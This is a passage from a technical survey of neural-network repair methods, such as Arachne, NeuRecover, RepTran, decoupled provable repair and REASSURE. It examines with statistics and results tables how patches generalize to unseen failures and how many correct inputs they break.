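A repair rate of 60 out of 100 is an estimate of how often the patch would correct other failures of the same type. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For an observed rate p on n failures, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting p = 0.6 and n = 100 gives a range of about 50% to 69%. The break rate of 90 in 9,000 is much more precise, at 0.8% to 1.2%. *RoboBugBench* (2026), which tests language models on faults in robot software, gives such intervals for its own repair rates. Its best model repaired 12 of 33 faults, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22% to 53%.

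Many network repairs are tested on even fewer failures. The 18 benchmarks of Ishimoto and colleagues contain between 8 and 42 unseen failures each. With eight failures, the interval for a patch that corrects six is 41% to 93%. Ishimoto and colleagues ran each repair five times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of randomness in the search, but five runs on the same eight photographs can't show how a patch would do on others. The interval also assumes that the failures are independent, so ten frames of the same stop sign should not count as ten failures.

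### Control patches

A high repair rate on unseen failures shows that the patch generalizes, but not why. The engineer can rule out some explanations by making other patches from the same repair set and testing them on the same held-out inputs.

One control uses the same search procedure to change the same number of randomly chosen weights. If it does as well as the original patch, fault localization contributed nothing. Ishimoto and colleagues ran this control on their method, RepTran, which changed 472 weights in an image classifier. RepTran corrected an average of 74.7% of unseen failures, while changing random sets of weights corrected 8.3%. The gap was narrower on the clothing images, where changing the weights that Sohn and colleagues located corrected 8.7% of the failures used for repair, and changing randomly chosen weights corrected 5.4%.

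Beating random weights does not prove that the chosen weights caused the failures. RepTran also broke more correct inputs, 1.5% against 0.2%, and Ishimoto and colleagues suggest that it tends to select weights with a strong influence on the outputs. Changing such weights might correct many failures regardless of what caused them. A stricter control would use random weights with a similar influence.

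A second control shifts only the decision threshold. The engineer leaves the weights unchanged and raises the constant b in the score for "stop" until this corrects as many repair-set failures as the patch does. If the shift also corrects as many unseen failures as the patch and breaks no more correct inputs, the patch has achieved nothing beyond making the network more likely to answer "stop".

Per-class accuracy can show when a threshold shift is a likely explanation. When Sohn and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 classifier that often mistook cats for dogs, accuracy on cats rose by 40 points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. The data contain about as many cats as dogs, so the two changes nearly cancel in the overall accuracy. The search for that patch gave each failure ten times the weight of a correct input. With equal weights, accuracy on cats rose by 5.7 points and accuracy on dogs fell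 by 3.8. A threshold shift would produce the same pattern, with the size of the trade depending on how far the threshold moves. The pattern doesn't prove that the patch did nothing more, so the engineer still needs to run the control.

The third control fine-tunes all the network's weights on the repair set. It tests whether restricting the patch to a few weights improves generalization beyond what the same data would produce anyway. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning on the same repair set, including its correct inputs. One version continued until the network got the whole repair set right. Another changed only one layer, held back a quarter of the repair set, and stopped when accuracy on that quarter began to fall.

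Fine-tuning is a fair control only if the engineer chooses its settings as carefully as the patch's. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparisons on the foggy digits, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by 56.0 points with one learning rate and 8.3 with another. The engineer should choose these settings on the validation set. Sohn and colleagues add a useful intermediate control, which retrains only the located weights and freezes the rest. If this control does as well as the patch, the patch's benefit comes from the choice of weights, not from the search for their new values.

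### Which failures count as similar

The generalization set depends on a definition of "similar", and the simplest definition uses labels. Ishimoto and colleagues group failures by label in three ways. RepTran's average repair rate on unseen failures was 88% for inputs of one class that the network assigns to one particular wrong class, 48% for all inputs that it wrongly assigns to a given class, and 89% for all inputs of a given class that it fails to recognize. The 48% rate is probably low because those failures need different corrections. To stop a network from calling other signs "stop", a patch has to make a different class score highest for each kind of sign, whereas stop signs that the network fails to recognize all need a higher score for "stop".

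Errors with the same label can have different causes. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) examined a network that classifies gaze direction. Some images it wrongly labeled "top center" showed an eye looking straight ahead, a direction the network had not learned to detect. In others, the gaze angle was close to the boundary between two classes. The first cause also produced other wrong labels, such as "top left". A generalization set defined by the label "top center" would mix the two causes and miss part of the first.

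Sometimes the failures share no visible feature. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a classifier on up to 752 photographs from a collection that modern networks commonly misclassify. They found no common feature to which the repair should generalize, so they built no generalization set for that task. An engineer can still hold back a random quarter of the failures to test whether correcting some difficult photographs helps with others from the same collection. However, a poor result is harder to interpret because the failures may have no common cause for the patch to remove.

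An algorithm can also look for groups. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) clusters misclassified inputs and assumes that different clusters reflect distinct problems in the network, which it describes as an approximation. *CAFD* (2026) still relies on this approach. It uses VGG-16, an existing image network, to turn each failing image into a list of features, shortens the lists, and groups images whose lists are similar. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compared 99 such procedures. When the kinds of failure were equally common, 94.3% of the images in the best procedure's clusters showed the same kind of failure as the rest of their cluster, and the clusters covered 96.7% of the kinds present.

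Holding back part of each cluster tests whether a patch corrects similar failures that weren't used to make it, and holding back a whole neighboring cluster tests how far the patch's effect extends. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) applies the second test to AI agents that revise their own skills, which are reusable procedures for tasks. After one round of repair, skills passed 95.6% of the tests on inputs used for the repair and 90.2% of those on neighboring clusters. Skills that needed no repair had a similar gap, 96.4% against 91.8%, so repair accounts for little of the difference. The gap reached 7.2 points after three rounds, but only about 2% of the 300 cases needed that many.

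The features used for clustering should not come from the layer that the patch changes. Edits tend to affect inputs with similar activations, as in the language models that Baser and colleagues tested. A generalization set chosen by activations in the patched layer would therefore consist of the inputs that the patch is most likely to change, and good results on it would be weak evidence that the patch corrects other failures with the same cause.

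Whether a patch appears to generalize can depend on which failures count as similar to the repaired ones. In the worked example, the patch corrects 60% of unseen failures if "similar" means the same confusion between two classes. If it means any error the network makes, the same patch corrects 70 of 950, or 7%. An engineer who chooses the definition after seeing the results can call the same patch a success or an overfit. The definition therefore has to come before the patch, and it should match the patch's purpose. If the purpose is to make a car stop at stop signs, the relevant failures are all the stop signs the network misses, whichever wrong label it gives them.

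## How patches found by search do on unseen failures

Arachne searches for new values for a few weights by generating many candidate patches, testing them on the repair set, and building new candidates from the ones that do well. This search doesn't guarantee that a patch will work, even on the repair set, so the evidence for it is experimental. In experiments, its patches often corrected more than half of the unseen failures of the type they targeted. Much of that success may come from making the network favor one class over another.

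### How Arachne chooses and changes weights

Sohn and colleagues described a first version in 2019 and published a heavily revised one in 2023. The revised version starts by computing two numbers for every weight. The first, gradient loss, is the size of the derivative ∂L/∂w, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would change the loss. The second, forward impact, estimates how much the weight contributes to the network's output. For a weight wᵢⱼ that connects unit i to unit j in the next layer, it is

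(oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) · ∂O/∂oⱼ,

where oᵢ is the average output of unit i and O is the network's final output. The fraction is the weight's share of everything that flows into unit j, and the derivative is the sensitivity of the final output to unit j.

A weight that matters for the failures may matter just as much for inputs the network gets right. Arachne therefore computes both numbers twice, on the failing inputs and on an equally large random sample of correct ones. It then divides the value on failing inputs by one plus the value on correct inputs. The added one prevents division by zero, but it also weakens the comparison when the value on correct inputs is far below one, because dividing then barely changes the value on failing inputs. This is likely for gradient loss, because a trained network has little loss on inputs it classifies correctly.

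Each weight now has two ratios, and Arachne keeps the weights on the Pareto front, which are those for which no other weight is higher in both ratios. If three weights have the ratios (5, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2), Arachne keeps the first two and drops the third, because (3, 3) is higher in both. The engineer doesn't set the number of weights kept. In one set of experiments, it averaged between 8 and 14, depending on the network.

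Arachne searches with differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate patches over many rounds. Each candidate is a list of new values for the chosen weights. Arachne starts with 100 candidates, drawing their values from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights in the layer. In each round, for each candidate, it picks three others, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and computes x₁ + F·(x₂ − x₃), with F between 0.5 and 1. It copies most of the resulting values into the candidate and keeps the new version if its fitness is at least as high as before. The search ends after 100 rounds, or after ten rounds without a better patch.

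The fitness of a candidate X is

fitness(X) = Σ score(correct inputs) + α · Σ score(failing inputs).

An input scores 1 if the patched network labels it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if not. The partial score rewards a patch for bringing a failure closer to the right answer, and the cap at 1 means a patch gains nothing by raising confidence on inputs that are already right. The number α, usually 10, sets how much more a failing input counts than a correct one. The formula doesn't penalize large changes, so a patch can change its few weights by a large amount.

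The simpler 2019 version considered only the weights that feed the last layer and ranked them using only the failing inputs. It searched with particle swarm optimization, in which each candidate moves toward the best values that it and the group have found so far.

### Unseen failures of the same type

In their main test of generalization, Sohn and colleagues worked on one type of error at a time, such as cats that the network labels as dogs, and gave Arachne every error of that type from one half of the test set.

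The most common error of a CIFAR-10 classifier was labeling cats as dogs. Patches for this error corrected 83% of the seen cases on average and 71% of the unseen ones (74 of about 104). Across the ten most common types of error, patches corrected 51% to 83% of seen errors and 47% to 78% of unseen ones. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, patches for shirts labeled as T-shirts corrected 75% of seen errors and 59% of unseen ones. On both datasets, the repair rate for the ten most common errors was at least about three-quarters as high on unseen images as on seen ones. The patches therefore overfitted somewhat, but far less than if they had only memorized the seen failures.

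The traffic-sign results were erratic. The network made few errors of any one type, roughly 11 to 17 in each half. One set of patches corrected all 13 seen errors and 11 of 12 unseen ones, another corrected one of 11 seen errors and no unseen ones, and a third left the network with slightly more errors of the targeted type than before. Sohn and colleagues suspect that patches based on so few failures are close to random or overfitted. These are the least reassuring of their results, but the most relevant to an engineer who has only twelve misread stop signs to work from.

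The main comparison is with Apricot, an earlier method based on retraining. Apricot trains several copies of the network on parts of the training data. When the original network gets an input wrong, Apricot moves that network's weights toward those of the copies that get it right and away from those of the copies that don't, then trains it further. Across 15 combinations of five networks and three types of error, Arachne's patches removed 61.3% of the unseen errors, compared with 10.2% for Apricot. Arachne was also faster, taking minutes rather than hours.

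The comparison was set up in several ways that favor Arachne. Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy, so Sohn and colleagues had to adapt it to single types of error. They also cut its extra training from 20 passes through the data to five and ran it once per error, against 30 runs for Arachne. Apricot changed nothing on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. On the third, it raised test accuracy from 76.4% to between 77.6% and 78.7%, while Arachne lowered it to between 74.0% and 75.3%, which reflects the methods' different purposes. On the clothing and traffic-sign networks, the two methods did about equally well, except on shirts labeled as T-shirts. Arachne's patches reduced test accuracy in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the average change over all 15 was a drop of 0.8 points.

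Retraining only the located weights hardly changed the number of targeted errors. Sohn and colleagues suggest that gradient descent gets stuck where differential evolution does not. If so, Arachne's repair rates depend on the search method as well as the choice of weights.

### Moving the boundary between two classes

Because the network confuses some cats and dogs, making it more likely to label an image as a cat will correct some errors on cats but cause more on dogs. That would explain why this patch, as already noted, gained about 40 points of accuracy on cats and lost 37 on dogs at α = 10.

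The 40-point gain in accuracy on cats is too large to come from the targeted error alone. The unseen half of the test set contains about 500 cats, and the network had labeled about 104 of them as dogs. Correcting all of these would raise accuracy on cats by 21 points. At least 19 points must therefore come from cats that the network had labeled as something other than dogs, which suggests that the patch raised the score for "cat" in general. The patched network classified about 200 more cats correctly, but about 185 fewer dogs.

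A general shift would also explain why the patch did so well on unseen errors. Suppose an engineer raises only the constant in the score for "cat" until 83% of the seen errors disappear. The shift will remove about 83% of the unseen errors too, because both sets come from halves of the same test set and a single adjustable number leaves almost no room for overfitting. A high repair rate on unseen errors of one type is therefore weak evidence that the patch corrected whatever made the network confuse cats with dogs. The drop from 83% on seen errors to 71% on unseen ones suggests that Arachne's dozen or so weights also fitted some peculiarities of the images it was shown. Sohn and colleagues did not run the threshold-shift control that could separate the two effects.

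The fitness function explains why a large α leads to such exchanges. Take a failing input with a loss of 1, which scores 0.5. Correcting it adds 0.5α to the fitness, or 5 when α is 10. A correct input that moves just across the boundary between two classes has a loss of about 0.7 and scores 0.59 instead of 1, so breaking it lowers the fitness by 0.41. Correcting one failure therefore raises the fitness even if it breaks twelve such inputs at α = 10, but only one at α = 1.

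The experiments followed this pattern. At α = 1 both changes were small, and the network lost two correct dog classifications for every three correct cat classifications it gained. At α = 10 the ratio was nearly one to one. On the clothing images, both classes moved by less than a point at α = 1, but at α = 10 the repaired class gained 19 points and the other lost 24. The traffic-sign network showed the same trend with much smaller changes.

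The 2019 version also fixed some errors while introducing others, but it used much less information. Sohn and colleagues deliberately undertrained a network, then gave the repair method five training images at a time of cats that the network had misclassified as dogs. The patches reduced this error by 27.5% across the training data and by 21.3% on test images. The training data contained more than 500 such errors, so five examples were enough to correct well over a hundred. Most of the newly misclassified images were dogs. The researchers interpreted this as the network labeling more images as cats at the expense of dogs.

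Some patches are meant to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. The gender classifier that Sohn and colleagues trained on mostly male faces mislabeled 13.2% of female faces and 2.7% of male ones. After a repair based on 18 mislabeled female faces, with α set to 2, the rates were 11.5% and 5.6%. The gap shrank from 10.5 points to 5.9, mostly because the network mislabeled more men. If 22% of the faces in the test images are female, as in the whole collection, the patch mislabeled about six more male faces for every female face it corrected. *FairFLRep* (2025), a later method, chooses weights using the same two measures but computes them separately for each group of people. It uses particle swarm optimization to search for weight values that make the network fairer while preserving its accuracy.

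One result suggests that repair can be more selective. Sohn and colleagues patched a network that classified messages to airlines by mood and often mislabeled complaints as neutral. The people who labeled the data had also recorded their confidence, which was high for the messages the patch corrected and low for those it left wrong, so the patch mostly fixed clear complaints. However, a patch that only shifted the boundary between labels could have the same effect if clear complaints were already closer to the right label.

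### Patches for mixed failures

Moving a boundary helps less when the failures have nothing in common, because different errors require moving it in different directions. When Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of all failures on CIFAR-10, the patches corrected 10.8% of those failures and 7.4% of all failures. That works out to about 7.0% of the unseen failures, a tenth of the rate for unseen cats labeled as dogs.

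Arachne's patches broke slightly more images than they corrected, and the break rate was about 3.1% of correct inputs, ten times the 0.3% given in the paper's conclusion. The paper's text gives a rate of 0.31% for this experiment, but its results table gives 0.031, or 3.1%. Only the higher rate fits the average net loss of 14.4 images listed in the same table. At a test accuracy of 72.49% on 10,000 images, the network classified 7,249 correctly and 2,751 incorrectly, and the patches corrected 7.4% of the 2,751, or about 204. A break rate of 0.31% would mean 22 broken images and a net gain of about 180. A rate of 3.1% would mean 225 broken images and a net loss of about 20, which is consistent with 14.4 after allowing for rounding.

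The experiment also compared Arachne's choice of weights with two alternatives. One chose the same number of weights by largest gradient loss, and the other chose them at random. All three then used the same search.

| Network | Choice of weights | Shown failures fixed | All failures fixed | Correct inputs broken | Net change in correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 10.8% | 7.4% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
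| CIFAR-10 | gradient loss | 13.6% | 11.7% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Clothing | Arachne | 8.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Clothing | gradient loss | 9.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| Clothing | random | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | Arachne | 13.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | gradient loss | 10.7% | 6.8% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| Traffic signs | random | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

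The traffic-sign rows contain another inconsistency. Sohn and colleagues report a test accuracy of 97.41% for this network, which implies about 330 failures, but they also give a tenth of its failures as 125, which implies about 1,250. The net changes in the table fit the larger number, so the network they patched was probably less accurate than the paper states.

On CIFAR-10, patching the weights Arachne chose broke about 1.1 images for each one it corrected, clearly better than the 1.3 for weights chosen by gradient loss. The difference was small on the other two networks. Randomly chosen weights had too little influence to correct much or do much harm, but on CIFAR-10 they were the only choice that left the network more accurate. Localization here mainly found weights with enough influence to change labels, rather than weights that could be adjusted to correct failures without affecting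 other inputs.

### Finding a weight that someone has damaged

Sohn and colleagues deliberately damaged a single weight and checked how high each localization method ranked it. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the share of the other weights ranked below the damaged one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Arachne's method averaged 0.995 on both the CIFAR-10 and clothing networks and 1.000 on traffic signs. Gradient loss alone scored 0.988, 0.924 and 1.000 respectively, and random ranking scored about 0.48.

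The score of 0.9945 on the clothing network doesn't establish that a patch would usually include the damaged weight. The network has 79,400 weights. If the ranking covers all of them, about 440 undamaged weights ranked above the damaged one on average, though a few bad runs may account for much of that average. Arachne selected only about eight weights for a patch on that network. The test was also made easier by damaging only weights with an above-average effect on the output. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that in practice many weights jointly contribute to an error, so each has a weaker effect than in this test.

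Recent experiments with AI agents show a similar gap between planted faults and faults that arise in training. *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) tested agents on five kinds of planted fault, such as reversing the sign of a weight or exchanging pairs of classes in the final layer. The agents diagnosed and repaired all 15 damaged networks. Each fault had an exact inverse and left a visible trace, such as an average activation that was the negative of the value stored in the network.

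Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani instead took a network that recognizes 12 animal breeds and damaged it with further training in which photographs of six breeds were labeled as two others. They gave a language model the damaged weights and a full description of the faulty training. When the network had gone through eight rounds of that training, its accuracy after the language model's repair was 29.9 points lower than the original network's on the six mislabeled breeds and 8.0 points higher on the two others. The repair mainly removed a uniform shift in each row of weights, which made up most of the damage early on but a shrinking share as the damage spread into the hidden units.

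Natural failures have no damaged weight to find, and the 2019 experiments suggest that the choice of weights was unstable. Sohn and colleagues ran the localization 30 times on the CIFAR-10 network, each time with five different cats that the network had labeled as dogs. The localization chose about five weights per run and 86 different weights in all, compared with about 163 if the runs had shared none. When the five failures were of random types, the total rose to 145. So errors of one type share some influential weights, but no small, fixed set explains them all.

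That choice of weights still affected the search. When the task was to correct a single training image, patches to the located weights succeeded in 37% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs. Patches to weights chosen by gradient loss alone succeeded in 23% and 33% of runs, and patches to randomly chosen weights never succeeded.

### Using the training history to limit damage

*NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) attributes Arachne's damage to a localization step that ignores correct inputs. This criticism applies to the 2019 version, which ranked weights using failing inputs alone. NeuRecover, the method the paper proposes, compares the final network with a copy saved one epoch earlier in training. It identifies the inputs that only the earlier copy got right and those that only the final network gets right.

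NeuRecover then looks for weights that changed a lot in between and strongly affect the first group, and excludes those that strongly affect the second. The idea is that an input the network once classified correctly should be easy to recover, and that weights which helped other inputs should not be changed. The search again uses particle swarm optimization, with a fitness function based on the shares of failures corrected and correct inputs preserved rather than the raw numbers. It uses the correct inputs with the largest errors, which lie closest to a boundary and are easiest to break.

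Tokui and colleagues tested the method on cats labeled as dogs and shirts labeled as T-shirts, with their own implementation of the 2019 Arachne as the baseline. They made the patches on one part of the data and measured them on the test set:

| Data and network | NeuRecover: target failures fixed | NeuRecover: correct inputs broken | Arachne: target failures fixed | Arachne: correct inputs broken |
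|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12.4% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6% | 0.5% | 33.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 49.4% | 23.7% |
| Clothing, 8 layers | 8.2% | 0.5% | 19.1% | 2.9% |
| Clothing, VGG16 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Clothing, VGG19 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 70.3% | 15.7% |

On average, NeuRecover broke a tenth as many correct inputs as Arachne and corrected a sixth as many target failures. On the VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, NeuRecover corrected about 16 target failures and broke 40 correct images, while Arachne corrected 113 and broke 301. NeuRecover's patch still raised overall accuracy by 0.3 points, because it also corrected other errors, whereas Arachne's lowered it by 1.0. Arachne's patches again mostly broke images of dogs and T-shirts, so the exchange between two classes also appeared in an independent implementation. The most extreme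 figures come from the VGG19 networks, which had trained for only ten epochs and classified 58% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly before the repair.

Training history may not be the main reason NeuRecover limits regressions. When Tokui and colleagues replaced only its fitness function with Arachne's, the break rate rose in eight of nine networks, for example from 4.1% to 18.7% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Ignoring the inputs that had improved during training raised the break rate in seven networks, usually by much less, and ignoring how much each weight had changed raised it in only five. Regressions therefore seem to depend more on how the fitness function scores correct inputs than on which weights the search may change.

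### Later search methods

RepTran, by Ishimoto and colleagues, extends Arachne to vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. It multiplies Arachne's two measures for each weight by a score for the unit that the weight connects to. The score is high if the unit is very active on failing inputs and its activity varies differently on them than on correct ones. In tests of both methods, RepTran corrected 74.7% of unseen target failures and broke 1.5% of correct inputs, while Arachne corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%.

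Those percentages refer to groups of very different sizes. In its best case, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 unseen failures but broke about 80 of some 9,100 correctly classified images, or 0.9%. Over all 18 tests, RepTran's average patch corrected about 15 target failures and broke about 130 correct images, while Arachne's corrected about three and broke about 13. These counts leave out any other errors that the patches happened to correct, so they don't measure the change in overall accuracy. They do suggest that RepTran's higher repair rate came with more broken images per corrected failure.

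Ishimoto and colleagues also varied α from 1 to 10 and found no effect on either rate, although α had made a large difference in Arachne. This is probably because their fitness function averages the scores of the failing inputs and the correct inputs separately, then weights the two averages. One repair set had 19 failures and about 9,100 correct images, so each failure counts as much as about 480 correct images even when α is 1. At any of the values they tried, the search will therefore break many correct inputs to fix one failure.

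Most of RepTran's advantage over Arachne came from changing more weights. Arachne changed an average of 11 of the layer's 4.7 million weights, and RepTran changed 472. When Ishimoto and colleagues had a variant of Arachne change 472 weights, it did about as well as RepTran. Yet in the median comparison, only 13% of the weights chosen by either method were chosen by both. If mostly different sets of weights can correct the same failures about equally well, a successful patch is poor evidence that the failures came from the weights it changed.

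*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes backdoors by comparing the faulty network with a clean copy. An attacker creates a backdoor by training a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. The paper's method, SHARPEN, estimates how much each unit contributes to the answer in each network, then changes the units whose contributions differ most. Accuracy on ordinary images typically fell by less than 2%. This approach suits planted faults, but a network with ordinary failures has no clean copy to compare against.

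## How exact patches from constraint solvers spread to other inputs

Unlike Arachne's search, a constraint solver can guarantee that the patched network will give a correct output on every input in the repair set, but the guarantee does not cover any other input. In experiments, patches from provable repair have corrected anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the similar failures outside the repair set. Some patches caused no errors on the tested inputs that the network had handled correctly, while others changed most of the network's outputs.

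### The smallest change to the last layer

Goldberger, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, looked for the smallest weight change that corrects a network's output on a given set of inputs. The search is easiest in the last layer, because the scores are linear in that layer's weights. Requiring an image's true class to score higher than another class is then a linear inequality in the weight changes. Finding the smallest change is therefore a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and solvers handle even large linear programs quickly.

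Earlier layers are much harder to repair, because changing a weight there can switch later ReLU units on or off, and the solver has to consider the possible combinations of on and off units. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, Goldberger and colleagues' method repaired only three inputs of an aircraft-advisory network in a few days.

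Even the smallest weight change that corrects the chosen inputs can greatly reduce accuracy on others. Fu and Li measured the accuracy of patched digit classifiers that Goldberger and colleagues had published. The original network classified 96.8% of test digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 87.5% after a patch for one image, 57.1% after a patch for five, and 6.7% after a patch for 25.

The unusual task may explain part of the damage. The network had learned arbitrary labels for a set of "watermark" images, and the patch had to change each of those labels to any other. The patched network's 6.7% accuracy is below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, which suggests that the patch pushed ordinary digits, as well as the watermarks, away from their old labels.

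### Making the output linear in one layer's weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the switching problem by using two copies of the network. In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights determine both which units are on and what values those units pass on. Here, one copy, the activation channel, stays fixed and determines which units are on for a given input, while the other, the value channel, computes the output. Each unit in the value channel outputs its weighted sum, even if negative, when the matching unit in the activation channel is on, and zero otherwise. Before the repair, both copies have the same weights, so this "decoupled" network computes exactly the same function as the original.

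The patch changes one layer of the value channel. Since this can't switch any unit on or off, the first-order rule becomes exact:

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)·Δ,

where Δ lists the weight changes and J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. Any requirement that is linear in the outputs, such as one score exceeding another, is therefore linear in Δ. A solver can find the smallest Δ, measured by the sum of the changes' sizes or by the largest of them, or prove that no change to that layer of the value channel meets the requirements.

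Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network that has a single input x. For x between 0 and 2, its output is −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), which equals −x up to x = 1 and stays at −1 after that. The repair must lower the output at 0.5 from −0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and raise the output at 1.5 from −1 to between −0.2 and 0. The smallest solution adds 0.6 to the weight from x to the first unit and 1.13 to the weight from x to the second. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, each at the limit of its required range.

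The patch also changes the output for every other positive x. At x = 2, the output rises from −1 to about 0.07. The original output was continuous at x = 1, but the patched output jumps from about −1.6 just below that point to about −0.47 just above it. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore get very different outputs, which Fu and Li count as a defect of the method.

The patch doesn't change the activation channel, so the boundaries of the linear regions stay where they were. This lets the solver guarantee correct outputs on infinitely many inputs. Within a linear region the network is linear, so if its outputs meet a linear requirement at the corners of a shape, they meet it everywhere inside. To repair a whole line or polygon of inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur cut it along the region boundaries and give the solver only the corners of the pieces, which they call key points. The limiting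 step is finding the pieces, which they can do for lines in large networks and for polygons in medium-sized ones.

### Three tests of decoupled patches

The first test used SqueezeNet, an 18-layer photograph classifier that was correct on 93.6% of ordinary images from nine classes but only 18.6% of the 752 difficult photographs described earlier. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to patch each of ten layers, with repair sets of 100, 200, 400 and all 752 difficult photographs. In the best layer, the patches corrected every photograph in the repair set, with drawdowns of 3.6, 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3 points for the four set sizes. Fine-tuning all the weights until the network classified every photograph in the repair set correctly led to drawdowns of 8.2 to 15.4 points.

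In the worst layer, the patches for the same photographs were just as exact but lowered accuracy by 39.0 to 58.8 points. Patching layers closer to the output generally did less damage. The results for the best layer slightly understate the damage, because Sotoudeh and Thakur picked that layer by its drawdown on the same 500 or so images they used to report drawdown.

This test had no generalization set, but the version of fine-tuning that changes one layer gives a hint about generalization. It stopped when accuracy on its held-back photographs began to fall, and by then it classified between 18% and 28% of the repair set correctly, barely more than before fine-tuning. Learning some of the difficult photographs apparently did little for the others, though a chance dip in accuracy could also have stopped the training early.

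For the second test, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters. Each item in the repair set was a line of images running from a clear digit to the same digit in fog, so the patch had to work for every density of fog in between. A hundred lines produced 16,024 key points. Before the repair, the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 other foggy digits was 19.5%. The table shows its accuracy on those digits after the repair, with the drawdown on clear digits in parentheses.

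| Lines repaired | Patch to layer 2 | Patch to layer 3 | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.2% (1.3) | 51.6% (5.7) | 47.0% (8.3) |
| 25 | 55.0% (1.8) | 57.8% (5.5) | 70.5% (3.8) |
| 50 | 57.8% (2.6) | 64.0% (5.9) | 75.3% (4.7) |
| 100 | 62.4% (2.4) | 65.5% (5.9) | 79.5% (3.2) |

With 100 lines, the patch to layer 3 raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits by 46 points, so it must have corrected at least 57% of the unseen failures. These patches generalized beyond their repair set.

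Restricting the change to one layer helped generalization only with ten lines. With 25 or more lines, fine-tuning all the weights generalized better than either patch, and its drawdown of 3.2 to 4.7 points was lower than that of the layer 3 patch. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe fine-tuning's advantage as slight and say that it came with higher drawdown. Its drawdown was higher only than that of the layer 2 patch, and it generalized better than that patch by at least 15 points.

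The table shows fine-tuning's results with the better of two learning rates. With the other, fine-tuning usually lowered accuracy on clear digits by more than 30 points, and one run ended with near-chance accuracy. Fine-tuning also used only points sampled from the lines, so it guaranteed nothing about the fog densities between them.

The third test used one of the ACAS Xu networks, which take five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and choose among five advisories. This network sometimes broke a safety rule that allowed only two of the five. Sotoudeh and Thakur patched its last layer so that it obeyed the rule everywhere on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of the input space. At each key point, the patched network had to choose whichever permitted advisory the original had scored higher.

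The patch corrected 5,176 of 5,466 unseen violations, or 94.7%, and broke none of 5,466 points that the network had handled correctly. Fine-tuning all the weights corrected slightly more violations but broke 650 of the correct points. Fine-tuning only one of the last two layers corrected every unseen violation and broke fewer than 1% of the correct points, but it left between 10 and 50 errors among the points sampled for the repair, where the original network had made only three. Only the exact patch satisfied the rule throughout the repair set, though it did not generalize best.

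### A patch confined to one linear region

REASSURE, the method of Fu and Li, leaves the original weights alone and adds a patch network that is active almost only in the linear region of the failing input. It starts with a linear function p(x) that would correct the outputs throughout that region, choosing the one whose largest value there is smallest. A second component, g(x), equals 1 inside the region and drops steeply to 0 outside it. REASSURE combines them by adding

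h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

to the network's output, where K is at least as large as any value of p in either direction. Inside the region, g is 1, the K terms cancel and h equals p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive input, so h is 0.

In the one-input network above, such a patch could raise the output between 1 and 2 from −1 to −0.2 by setting p to 0.8. If g falls to zero over a distance of 0.1, the patch adds 0.4 at x = 0.95 and nothing at x = 0.9 or below. The patch creates no jump in the output, and most inputs outside the region keep their old outputs exactly. Fu and Li prove that if g is steep enough, the patch changes nothing in regions that don't touch the repaired one, and adjoining regions that met the requirement still meet it.

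Every failing input in the same region also gets the correction. How much this helps depends on how many other failures the region contains. Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier using misclassified images from the test set, then measured accuracy on the whole test set:

| Images repaired | REASSURE | Decoupled patch | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
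| 20 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

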